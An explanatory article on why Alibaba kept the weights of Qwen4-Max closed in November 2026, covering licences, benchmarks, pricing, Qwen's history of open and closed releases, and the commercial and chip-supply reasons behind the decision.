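# Why Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, and what follows for open models

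## What Alibaba released in November 2026

The Chinese technology company Alibaba develops a family of AI models called Qwen. On 16 November 2026 it released the strongest of them, Qwen4-Max, as a service running on its own computers, but did not publish the weights, the numbers anyone else would need to run the model. Three months earlier it had put the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, online for anyone to download.

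Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max closed is news largely because Qwen is so popular. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Qwen has had more downloads than any other family of models with downloadable weights. Explaining what the decision changes, and for whom, requires a few technical terms.

### Weights, licences and ways to use a model

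A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer trains the model by feeding it text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The software that uses the weights to compute an answer is short by comparison, and much of it is public. So anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, or remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and the developer cannot take back a downloaded copy.

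An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, though programmers use that term more strictly. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and a good account of the training data, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, asks AI developers for both. Most developers of open-weight models keep at least the data private, so someone who downloads the weights can use and alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch. The press and the companies rarely observe the distinction. For example, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) uses "open-source" to describe a plan to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. When Alibaba promises to open-source a model, readers can safely assume only that it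 plans to release the weights.

A licence sets out what a person may do with the weights after downloading them. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow nearly any use, including commercial use. Some developers instead write custom licences, which typically leave most people free to use the model but put conditions on large businesses. An open-weight model can therefore still carry significant restrictions for a big company.

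Customers of a closed-weight model have no access to the weights. Their software sends requests over the internet to the owner's servers, through an interface known as an API, and gets answers back. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The owner sets the price, sees the requests, and can change or retire the model. Many customers also use open-weight models through an API, but any company with enough hardware can host those models and sell access, so the original developer has competition. Alibaba has no such competition for Qwen4-Max. *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed Alibaba as the only provider on the day of the release and the licence as proprietary.

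People who run models themselves mostly use ready-made software. vLLM serves a model to many users at once, grouping their requests to keep expensive graphics processors busy, and companies use it to build their own APIs. Ollama downloads a model with one command and runs it on a personal computer, usually in a quantised form, which stores each weight in fewer bits but somewhat lowers quality. Both programs need to load a file of weights, and none is available for Qwen4-Max.

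Qwen4-Max is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many parts (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 2.4 trillion total parameters, which are all its weights. These determine how much memory it needs, since the next token may use any of the experts. At one byte per weight, they take up about 2.4 terabytes. Only 71 billion parameters, about 3%, are active, meaning they are used for a given token. The active parameters determine how much computing each token takes, so Qwen4-Max needs about as much computing per token as a much smaller model.

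### The release

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November. Developers could use it through Token Plan, a subscription to Alibaba's models, and other users through the company's own applications, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba made the model generally available on 16 November through QwenCloud, where customers pay by the token. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) also lists three Alibaba applications that offer the model: Qwen Studio, the workplace assistant QwenWork and the programming tool Qoder.

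The model reads text, images and video and writes text. It accepts up to a million tokens in one request, which is very roughly 750,000 English words. The main network has 2.4 trillion parameters, and a kind of lookup table for short sequences of tokens has another 328 billion. Deutscher (2026) compares this table to a cache in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. The table is part of a new architecture, which also let Alibaba cut the active parameters by a quarter while keeping the main network the same size.

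Alibaba is selling the model more for long professional tasks than for conversation. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two of the company's demonstrations. In one, from car manufacturing, the time people spent programming the machining of a single part fell from 475 minutes to 24. In another, the model ran unattended for 48 hours, searched 2.7 million candidate molecules and, after four rounds of design, synthesis and testing, arrived at a new coolant, which the project then made. Alibaba chose these examples, so they are better evidence of what it hopes to charge for than of what an average customer will get.

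Qwen4-Max's dollar prices are $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). A request with a 100,000-token document and a 5,000-token answer would cost about 17 cents. Both prices are a quarter lower than those of Qwen3.8-Max. The price of cached input fell by 70%. Cached input is text that the customer has sent before and that the provider has kept in processed form to avoid repeating the work.

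| | Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the main network | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Input, per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Output, per million tokens | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.25 | $0.075 |
| Score on Work360 | 47.74 | 52.69 |
| Average cost of a Work360 task, in dollars | $4.43 | $1.67 |
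| Average cost of a Work360 task, in yuan | 26.58 | 11.16 |
| Weights | downloadable | unpublished |

### How good the model is

Alibaba's main claim was that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The full results were more modest. Alibaba published scores on 16 benchmarks. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed Korean account of the launch post, 박 (2026) counts four on which Qwen4-Max came first among the models compared. The top scores on the other twelve went to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

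How Qwen4-Max compares with its rivals at coding depends on the benchmark. On DeepSWE v1.1 it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, behind Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 and Opus 5.5 at 59.6. Stan, who gives these figures, calls the picture mixed, which seems right, because the two results together don't establish that Qwen4-Max is better at coding than its rivals.

The underlying network looks stronger against other Chinese models. Alibaba also tested the model after its first and largest stage of training, before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measured bits per byte, the average number of bits of information the model needs to predict each byte of a text, so lower is better. Qwen4-Max had the lowest figure of five models in each of four areas (general knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics), ahead of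 networks from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. 박 reports that it improved on Qwen3.8-Max by about 5% to 13%. However, Alibaba used its own test texts, and a better predictor does not always make a better assistant. Kimi K3.1, for example, beat Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench by a wide margin.

Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba withheld in November, succeeds a model that was already among the better ones in the world. Alibaba (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-Max placed fifth in Text Arena and second in Vision Arena, two outside rankings in which users compare the answers of unnamed models and vote for the better one. Qwen4-Max still trails the best models on most of Alibaba's own tests.

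### What a task costs

Alibaba emphasized Qwen4-Max's efficiency more than its rank. Its evidence comes from Work360, a benchmark the Qwen team built to imitate professional work. The benchmark covers 26 broad fields and 721 specialisms, according to *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026). Qwen4-Max raised the score on it by about a tenth, while the average cost of a task fell by 62% in dollars, or 58% in yuan. News reports quote either figure, often without mentioning the other.

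The two percentages differ because the ratio between Alibaba's yuan and dollar prices changed. For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba charged $2 abroad and 12 yuan in China per million input tokens, or 6 yuan to the dollar, and the model's two Work360 costs have the same ratio. For Qwen4-Max the ratio is about 6.7, close to the market exchange rate in November. Foreign customers had been paying somewhat more than Chinese ones for the same tokens, and the new model's pricing removed most of that surcharge. The 58% therefore better reflects changes in the model and its pricing in China, while a customer paying in dollars would see the 62%.

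Neither figure is purely a gain in efficiency. Qwen4-Max needed 24% or 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor for comparable work on Work360, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for, and almost half as many on Terminal-Bench. The larger Work360 reduction and the 25% cut in the standard price together lower the bill by 51%. The rest must come mainly from the much steeper price cut for cached input. That cut matters most to people who use the model as an agent to carry out a job in many steps, because an agent resends its growing history to the server at every step. People who ask short, unrelated questions have little cached input, so they should expect a smaller reduction.

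### What Alibaba has said about openness

Alibaba did not mention the weights of Qwen4-Max in the launch post. In 박's rendering of the closing paragraph, the Qwen team described Max as only the first look at Qwen4 and said that smaller models of the same lineage, trained with the same generation of techniques, would follow as open source.

News outlets word Alibaba's promise to release smaller Qwen4 models slightly differently. 凤凰网 reports Alibaba as saying that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models will become open source one after another, and 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news flash, uses nearly the same words. Deccan Chronicle says the smaller versions will be available "soon", while Deutscher says "further down the line". None gives a size, a date or a licence. "Medium-sized" is also vague when the largest model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba could keep its promise with models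 a hundredth as large. An earlier roadmap, reported by EconoTimes, was more specific. It named Flash and Plus models and one of 27 billion parameters for local deployment. On 17 November, the Qwen page on Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights, still had no Qwen4 models.

Alibaba published the code for one plugin on launch day, which lets the model deliver a usable first version of a long task and then improve it as the user comments. The plugin is open source, but it is an add-on to Qwen4-Max and can't replace it.

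When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, customers could also use the API before they could download the weights, so the absence of Qwen4-Max weights on launch day proves little by itself. But the August launch statement said the weights would come the following week. In November Alibaba made no such promise and spoke of smaller models instead, so an oversight is unlikely. Still, the decision did not break with long practice, because Alibaba had kept the weights of its Max models closed from the line's start in January 2025 until Qwen3.8-Max, as DeepLearning.AI recounts in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The summary line of Stan's article contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model that fits the contrast.

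Alibaba gave no reason in its launch post for keeping the weights closed, and the reports on the launch quote none from the company or anyone on the Qwen team. Executives had a chance to explain three days later, when they presented the quarterly results. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) describes them discussing the company's own chips, on which it is training the next generation of Qwen, and AI product revenue of 17.92 billion yuan (about $2.67 billion) for the quarter, but does not mention the closed weights. No explanation has reached the press, though a Qwen engineer may have given one somewhere reporters do not follow.

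EconoTimes mentions the model's new safeguards in the same sentence as worries that open-weight models endanger computer security, so a reader could easily conclude that Alibaba kept the weights closed for security reasons. The safeguards are real, but the reporter made the link between them and the closed weights, and Alibaba has not confirmed it.

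## Which Qwen models were open before, and which were not

Every Max model before Qwen3.8-Max was closed. Qwen announced that model in August 2026 on the GitHub page for its open models, calling it the first open release of the Max class.

Still, Stan's phrase "earlier Qwen flagships" has some basis. Alibaba has published large models since 2023, and at times the largest open one was arguably the best Qwen available. The table lists the main releases. In the model names, 397B, for example, means 397 billion total parameters, and A17B means that 17 billion of them are active.

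| Date | Model | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | 7 billion | open, own licence |
| November 2023 | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | open, own licence |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | open, own licence |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | open, own licence |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | undisclosed | closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
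| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | over 1 trillion | closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B | 35 and 27 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | undisclosed | closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | undisclosed | closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | open, custom licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
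| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus a lookup table of 51 billion | open, custom licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion, plus a lookup table of 328 billion | closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | open |

### The closed tier before August 2026

Alibaba launched Qwen as a chatbot in April 2023 and published the first weights that August. Until April 2025, the largest open model in most generations had 72 billion parameters, although Alibaba opened the larger Qwen1.5-110B in April 2024. With the Max line, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates to January 2025, Alibaba placed a closed model above its open ones.

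Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, describes the model as the company's largest and most capable, with over 1 trillion parameters, available through an API and the Qwen Chat application. Alibaba opened several smaller models the same month, including one of 235 billion parameters for images and video and one of 30 billion for speech. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, covers these releases and reports that Qwen3-Max was closed, like Alibaba's other Max models. Users who needed open weights could get a large, recent Qwen model, but not the largest one.

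Alibaba became less open with its models in the spring of 2026. The biggest open Qwen3.6 model had 35 billion parameters, under a tenth of the 397 billion in the open Qwen3.5 model released two months earlier. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, as it usually did with Max models, but it also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, from the tier below, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May. (The *Qwen 3.7 Max* entry in the directory There's AI For That gives 21 May but describes Qwen3-Max, so the exact day is uncertain.) Qwen's list of open releases on GitHub goes straight from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, with no Qwen3.7 models. Alibaba then sharply reversed direction in August by opening Qwen3.8-Max.

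### Whether the largest open model was the flagship

"Flagship" has no agreed meaning. If it means a Max-tier model, Alibaba opened one flagship and kept the others closed. It could also mean the best or largest model of a generation, in which case whether the flagship was open varies by generation.

Before 2025, Alibaba's largest open models could reasonably be considered its best, although it already sold some models only as a hosted service. The case is stronger for Qwen3-235B-A22B. It was the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model from April to September 2025, though Alibaba released a larger open model for programming in July. Qwen3-Max then came out with over four times as many parameters, but scored just below the smaller open model on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The comparison may not have been fair, because Qwen3-Max did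 not yet have a reasoning version, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Still, for several months of 2025, anyone could download a model about as good as Alibaba's best.

Qwen3.5 is another case where the loose use is fair. Alibaba began that generation in February 2026 by opening the 397-billion-parameter model, and reporters treated it as the company's previous big release. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) compares the new model's size with that of Qwen3.5 and skips the closed Qwen3.7-Max in between. A reader who followed Qwen mainly through such coverage could easily conclude that Alibaba had always opened its flagships.

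The claim is false for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 even under the loose definition. Alibaba titled its post on the open Qwen3.6-27B "Flagship-Level Coding in a 27B Dense Model", but the title compares a small model with a flagship, which implies that the flagship is a different model. QwenCloud's own site calls Qwen3.7 a flagship model and describes the Max version, which nobody outside Alibaba could download, as the largest and most capable of the series.

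DeepLearning.AI's two newsletters also give different dates for when Alibaba began keeping its top Qwen models closed. The one on Qwen3.7-Max dates the practice to late 2025, and the one on Qwen3.8-Max dates it to January 2025. The January date is right for the Max line. A closed model became clearly the best in the family around late 2025, though the open Qwen3.5 complicates even that date.

Stan's contrast therefore holds for Qwen3.8-Max, and for some older models if "flagship" is defined broadly enough to include them. It is misleading about the year before August 2026, when Alibaba kept the top model's weights closed in three of four generations.

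### What Alibaba opened in August 2026

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July, the same month Moonshot opened the somewhat larger Kimi K3. Subscribers could use the preview at a tenth of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). Alibaba dates the full launch to 3 August and DeepLearning.AI dates it to 2 August, probably because of the time difference between China and the United States.

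Qwen's own dated list says the promised Max weights appeared on 12 August and the Qwen3.8-27B weights on 14 August. Other accounts give earlier dates. DeepLearning.AI reports that Alibaba released both sets within a week of the launch, and *Qwen 3.8*, a set of personal notes on the models, dates the Max weights to 8 August and the 27B weights to 5 August. Qwen's list is the better source, and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) also dates the official release of the 27B weights to 14 August.

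Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max while it was the company's best model, whereas companies sometimes open a model only after replacing it. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. It ranked fifth overall and second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.

However, people who downloaded it got less than Alibaba's customers did. The files have their own name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and Alibaba reserves "Qwen3.8-Max" for the hosted service that it builds on them. Qwen sets out the differences in the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the weights:

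| | Downloadable weights | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | text only | text, images and video |
| Reasoning before each answer | always on | optional |
| Context length | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 1 million tokens by default |
| Built-in tools | none from Alibaba | included |

The missing vision was a real loss, since Alibaba advertised the model partly on its ability to look at its own work, such as a rendered web page, and correct it. Another drawback is that users can't turn reasoning off. Even with the effort set to "low", the model uses some computing time to reason about trivial requests.

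According to its model card, the open version handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend that to slightly more than a million. Doing so takes some configuration, and the longest contexts need a great deal of memory. Context length is therefore less of a limitation than some reports suggested. DeepLearning.AI, for example, reported that the open version did not support the full million tokens.

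The hosted and open versions could also diverge. On 2 September Alibaba updated the Qwen3.8-Max on its servers, improving its coding, visual analysis and tool use, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools*. API customers could switch to the update at once, but anyone running the August weights would have the older model until Alibaba published new ones.

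### The conditions in the licence

Five days before the weights came out, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) covered a report that Alibaba would charge large commercial users a share of their revenue from its next open model. According to press descriptions, the published licence does not set a share, but requires certain businesses to obtain a separate licence from Alibaba at a negotiated price.

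The requirement applies to businesses that offer "model as a service", which roughly means hosting the model and selling access to it, or an "AI work assistant", a product mainly for coding or office work. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives the threshold as $50 million of aggregate revenue in any 12 consecutive months and reports no geographic limits.

Accounts differ on whose revenue counts. Forkast and eWeek apply the $50 million threshold to the business as a whole, while DeepLearning.AI's wording applies it to the service or assistant that uses the model. The word "aggregate" favours the first reading. Under that reading, a big cloud company that earns only a few million dollars from hosting Qwen would need Alibaba's permission, but under the second it would not.

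Under a milder condition, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

Alibaba wrote similar terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model that it opened on 24 August as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model's Qwen Community License 1.0 names the same two kinds of business and has the same rule on credit, but it has no $50 million threshold, so even a start-up with no revenue must get a separate licence before it sells access to the model. The smaller model therefore has stricter terms, perhaps because many more companies can afford to host it.

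| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max License | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| Use inside a company | free | free | free |
| Selling access to the model, or a work assistant built on it | free | separate licence above $50 million in 12 months | separate licence before any commercial use |
| Crediting the model in very large products | no special rule | required | required |

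Under the Community License, translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside products with another main purpose do not count as work assistants. A company that only passes requests on to a model hosted elsewhere does not count as providing a model as a service. eWeek reports similar exclusions for the Max licence, including the one for internal use.

These exclusions weaken eWeek's own conclusion that any truly successful enterprise will eventually have to pay under the licence. A car manufacturer with billions in revenue could run Qwen3.8-Max for its engineers and owe Alibaba nothing. Only companies that would compete with Alibaba's API or with its applications Qoder and QwenWork have to negotiate.

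Forkast also describes the licence as a departure from the Apache 2.0 used for earlier Qwen models. The large models from 2025 and early 2026 did use Apache 2.0, but Alibaba had set its own terms before that. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users had to ask for a licence to use its 72-billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024. The newer conditions apply to much smaller companies, but only if they are in certain lines of business.

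### Whether Qwen is the most downloaded family

Alibaba describes Qwen as the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, based on its own figures. In August 2026, according to eWeek, the company counted more than 460 Qwen models on Hugging Face and ModelScope (Alibaba's site for sharing models), over 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivative models. The claim is plausible, but confirming it would require the same counts for rival families such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek.

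In an earlier announcement, apparently from September 2025, Alibaba Cloud reported over 600 million downloads and about 170,000 derivative models. In roughly a year, downloads grew about fivefold and the number of derivatives nearly doubled. The earlier download figure also included Wan, Alibaba's family of video models, so Qwen's own downloads may have grown faster.

Download counts are a weak measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for particular files and does not try to count people. If a company's software fetches a model each time it starts a new machine, one customer can add thousands of downloads in a month. Automated tests that load a small model after every change to a program have the same effect. Someone who downloads a model once and uses it daily for a year adds one. The count also misses copies that people get elsewhere, such as from Ollama's library.

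Derivatives are harder to inflate by accident, since somebody has to make and publish each one. They include models trained further for a language or a profession, but also plain conversions. *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4* (2026) is a quantised copy of Alibaba's model that NVIDIA published two days after the original. It is useful to people with NVIDIA's hardware but adds no new abilities. Alibaba's two announcements imply about 3,500 downloads per derivative in 2025 and 10,000 in 2026. More automated downloading could explain the increase, and so could more people using the models unmodified.

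Alibaba's totals do not show which sizes people download most. The Max weights can account for almost none of the 3 billion, though, because Alibaba was already citing that figure within days of releasing them. The Max model's Hugging Face page at one point showed 978 downloads in the past month, possibly very soon after the release. The family's downloads must come mostly from smaller models, and probably from quite small ones, which run on ordinary computers and need little computing power in automated tests. In early 2026 alone, Alibaba opened four Qwen3.5 models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Closing the Max tier again should therefore have little direct effect on the download count.

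Qwen's lead also looks smaller on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter ranks models by the tokens they process. Zhang reported that Chinese companies had developed eight of the top ten models in early August 2026, and named seven of those companies. Alibaba was not among them. The ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out models that people run on their own machines, where Qwen is probably strongest. But it suggests that in the week when Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen's huge number of downloads had not given the company a similar lead in selling access to models.

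## The commercial explanation

Alibaba may have kept the weights closed simply to earn more from its best model. Customers pay most for the strongest model of a generation, which is also the most expensive to train. Once its weights are public, any company with enough hardware can sell the model without having paid to train it.

Selling access to other developers' models is now an industry. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, names Together, Fireworks and SiliconFlow as third-party hosts that make much of their money this way. Coding tools and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the right to sell those tokens has become more valuable. The article compares this to an older dispute in software. From 2018 on, MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which had published their code, tightened their licences because cloud companies were selling that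 software as a service without paying them.

### Where the money from a million tokens goes

A customer who sends Qwen4-Max 800,000 tokens of new text and gets 200,000 tokens back pays $2.10 at Alibaba's list prices, $1.20 for the input and $0.90 for the output. Alibaba does not publish its running costs, but if it spent, for illustration, $1.00 of that on chips, electricity and staff, the other $1.10 could go towards training this model, research on the next one, and profit.

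Suppose Alibaba had published the weights under a permissive licence and the customer moved to a third-party host. The host has to offer a lower price, say $1.90. Its costs are probably a little higher, say $1.20, because Alibaba designed the model and has the most experience running it. The host keeps $0.70 and Alibaba gets nothing.

A licence that gives Alibaba a share of the host's revenue would lie between these cases. The last column of the table uses a share of 30%, the most Moonshot has reportedly asked of companies that host its Kimi models.

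| Per million tokens (running costs are assumed) | Alibaba serves the model | Host, no fee | Host, 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $2.10 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| Cost of running the model | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Host keeps | – | $0.70 | $0.13 |
| Alibaba has left for training, research and profit | $1.10 | $0 | $0.57 |

The host also affects what Alibaba can charge the customers who stay. If Alibaba matches the host's price of $1.90, it gives up $0.20 on every million tokens it still sells. Hosts have no training costs to recover, so competition among several of them could push the price down almost to their running costs. At $1.20, Alibaba would have only $0.20 left per million tokens and would need to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover each $100 million of training costs, compared with about 91 trillion at its list price.

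The example assumes that Alibaba would otherwise have made the sale. If an American bank refuses to send its data to a Chinese company, Alibaba loses nothing when the bank uses a host. Alibaba also loses little if its servers are already full, since another customer will take the place of the one who left. And if the host rents its machines from Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba still receives part of the $1.20.

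### The September-quarter results

Alibaba published its results for July to September on 19 November. Most figures below come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Chinese report on the results. Profit and loss figures are before interest, tax and some other items, and dollar amounts assume 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Compared with a year earlier |
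|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud and computing services: revenue | 60.97 | 9.1 | up 53% |
| Part of that from AI-related products | 17.92 | 2.7 | more than doubled |
| AI cloud and computing services: profit | 8.84 | 1.3 | up 121% |
| AI labs and applications: revenue | 4.44 | 0.7 | up 51% |
| AI labs and applications: loss | 10.50 | 1.6 | loss was 3.44 |
| Capital spending | 50.48 | 7.5 | up 60% |
| Free cash flow | −34.47 | −5.1 | larger outflow |

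The cloud business is profitable and its growth is accelerating. A year earlier its revenue was growing by 34%, according to a transcript of the November 2025 results call from the financial data company MarketBeat (2025). The AI labs and applications unit, which includes the consumer app, the office assistant and the laboratory that develops Qwen, spent roughly 3.4 yuan for every yuan it took in. Alibaba attributes the unit's larger loss to its investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app for more users.

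That loss does not mean Alibaba loses money on its models. Chief executive Eddie Wu listed access to models among the reasons for the cloud unit's growth, which suggests that the company counts API sales as cloud revenue. The laboratory trains its models on the cloud unit's machines. The cloud unit therefore seems to collect much of the income from Qwen while another unit carries much of the cost.

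Alibaba's finances give it a clear reason not to give away its most valuable model. Its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in the quarter, less than a third of its capital spending, so its free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, was negative. According to *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026), the company attributes the rise in capital spending to faster expansion of its computing capacity, more expensive chip components, processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases. Finance chief Xu Hong promised to improve the return on capital and to stop the outflow as early as possible. Wu expects that to happen in the second half of 2028.

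Alibaba was under more financial pressure when it opened Qwen3.8-Max than when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. In the June quarter it had a free cash outflow of 44.67 billion yuan (Alibaba, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告*, 2026), and its AI labs and applications unit lost 13.9 billion. It published the Qwen3.8-Max weights six weeks after that quarter ended. Both figures had improved by the September quarter, so financial strain alone cannot explain why the company changed course between August and November.

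Alibaba's reorganisations also don't fully explain its release decisions. Near the end of the first quarter of 2026, the company set up a business group called ATH and focused on selling tokens, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). That strategy fits well with its decision that spring to keep even the Plus model below its flagship closed, but Alibaba had the same strategy in August, when it opened the flagship.

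### Scarce computing power and in-house chips

On the November results call, Wu predicted that demand for computing power would exceed supply worldwide for several years, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He lowered the target for cloud revenue growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, citing new export controls on computing hardware and uncertain supplies. Alibaba may also scale back its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres.

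Wu's answer to the shortage is chips designed by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Since August, Alibaba has offered a system built from T-Head's M890 chip that can run models with over 2 trillion parameters, the size of Qwen4-Max. T-Head plans to start mass production of the V900, with three times the computing performance, in early 2027. Alibaba will allocate T-Head's best chips first to its own model development and to close partners, and will buy a wider range of chips to serve models to customers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*.

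A shortage of chips can be a reason to keep a model closed, because Alibaba wants to earn as much as possible from each chip. If it rents a chip to another company, it earns only the rent, but if it uses the chip to serve a model that nobody else has, it can charge for the model as well. If the weights were open, competing hosts would erode that extra charge. Wu also expects the close fit between Alibaba's chips and models to keep lowering its costs, and keeping a model closed ensures that all demand for it goes to Alibaba's own data centres.

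But a shortage of computing capacity can be a reason to open the weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It still planned to publish the weights within days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a developer use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Moonshot could keep selling subscriptions and API access.

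Chan's argument applies less well to Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest clouds and profits from serving models itself. It still partly applies, because Alibaba can't get all the chips it wants either. In the example above, the host with a 30% fee earns Alibaba $0.57 without using Alibaba's chips, which is money Alibaba couldn't have earned itself if its own servers were full.

Alibaba's prices do not suggest that it closed the weights to charge more. Qwen4-Max's standard price is a quarter lower than Qwen3.8-Max's, in line with the drop in active parameters, so Alibaba charges about the same per unit of computing as it did for Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone could host. But it may want to win customers first and raise prices later. Competition from Kimi and other strong models also limits what it can charge, whether or not anyone else can host Qwen4-Max.

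### What management has said about models

Wu has given a fairly consistent account of why Alibaba develops models. On the March 2026 results call, he argued that a stronger model makes Alibaba's other AI services more attractive to customers, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. In June, Alibaba told shareholders that growth in its cloud business now came from models, AI computing and agents instead of conventional computing and storage. In November, Wu said Alibaba would develop models and applications together, and that he was more optimistic about products that closely combine them.

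This strategy gives Alibaba a reason to keep its best model for its own products. If QwenWork and Qoder run on a model that rivals cannot get, they have an advantage that is not easily copied. But Wu's March argument is about how strong the model is, and a strong open model could also attract customers to Alibaba's other services.

Wu did not address the question directly in his prepared remarks in November. He named Qwen4-Max, gave its size and ranked it among the world's leading models for coding and agent tasks, but did not mention its weights. In his statement at the top of the June-quarter results, published on 20 August, he described the company's recent models as first-tier but did not mention openness. Alibaba had released the Qwen3.8-Max weights eight days earlier. These statements suggest that Wu does not present open weights to investors as an important part of the business. It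 is unclear from them whether he thinks open weights cost Alibaba sales.

### The case for an open flagship

Open models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. A developer who learns to build with a free Qwen model may later need more computing power or a stronger model, and Alibaba sells both. 虎嗅网 describes the small open Qwen models as a funnel into these paid services. This is a good reason to open small models but a weaker one to open the flagship, because small models account for most of Qwen's downloads and may be enough to attract developers. Alibaba can then charge those developers for access to a closed flagship.

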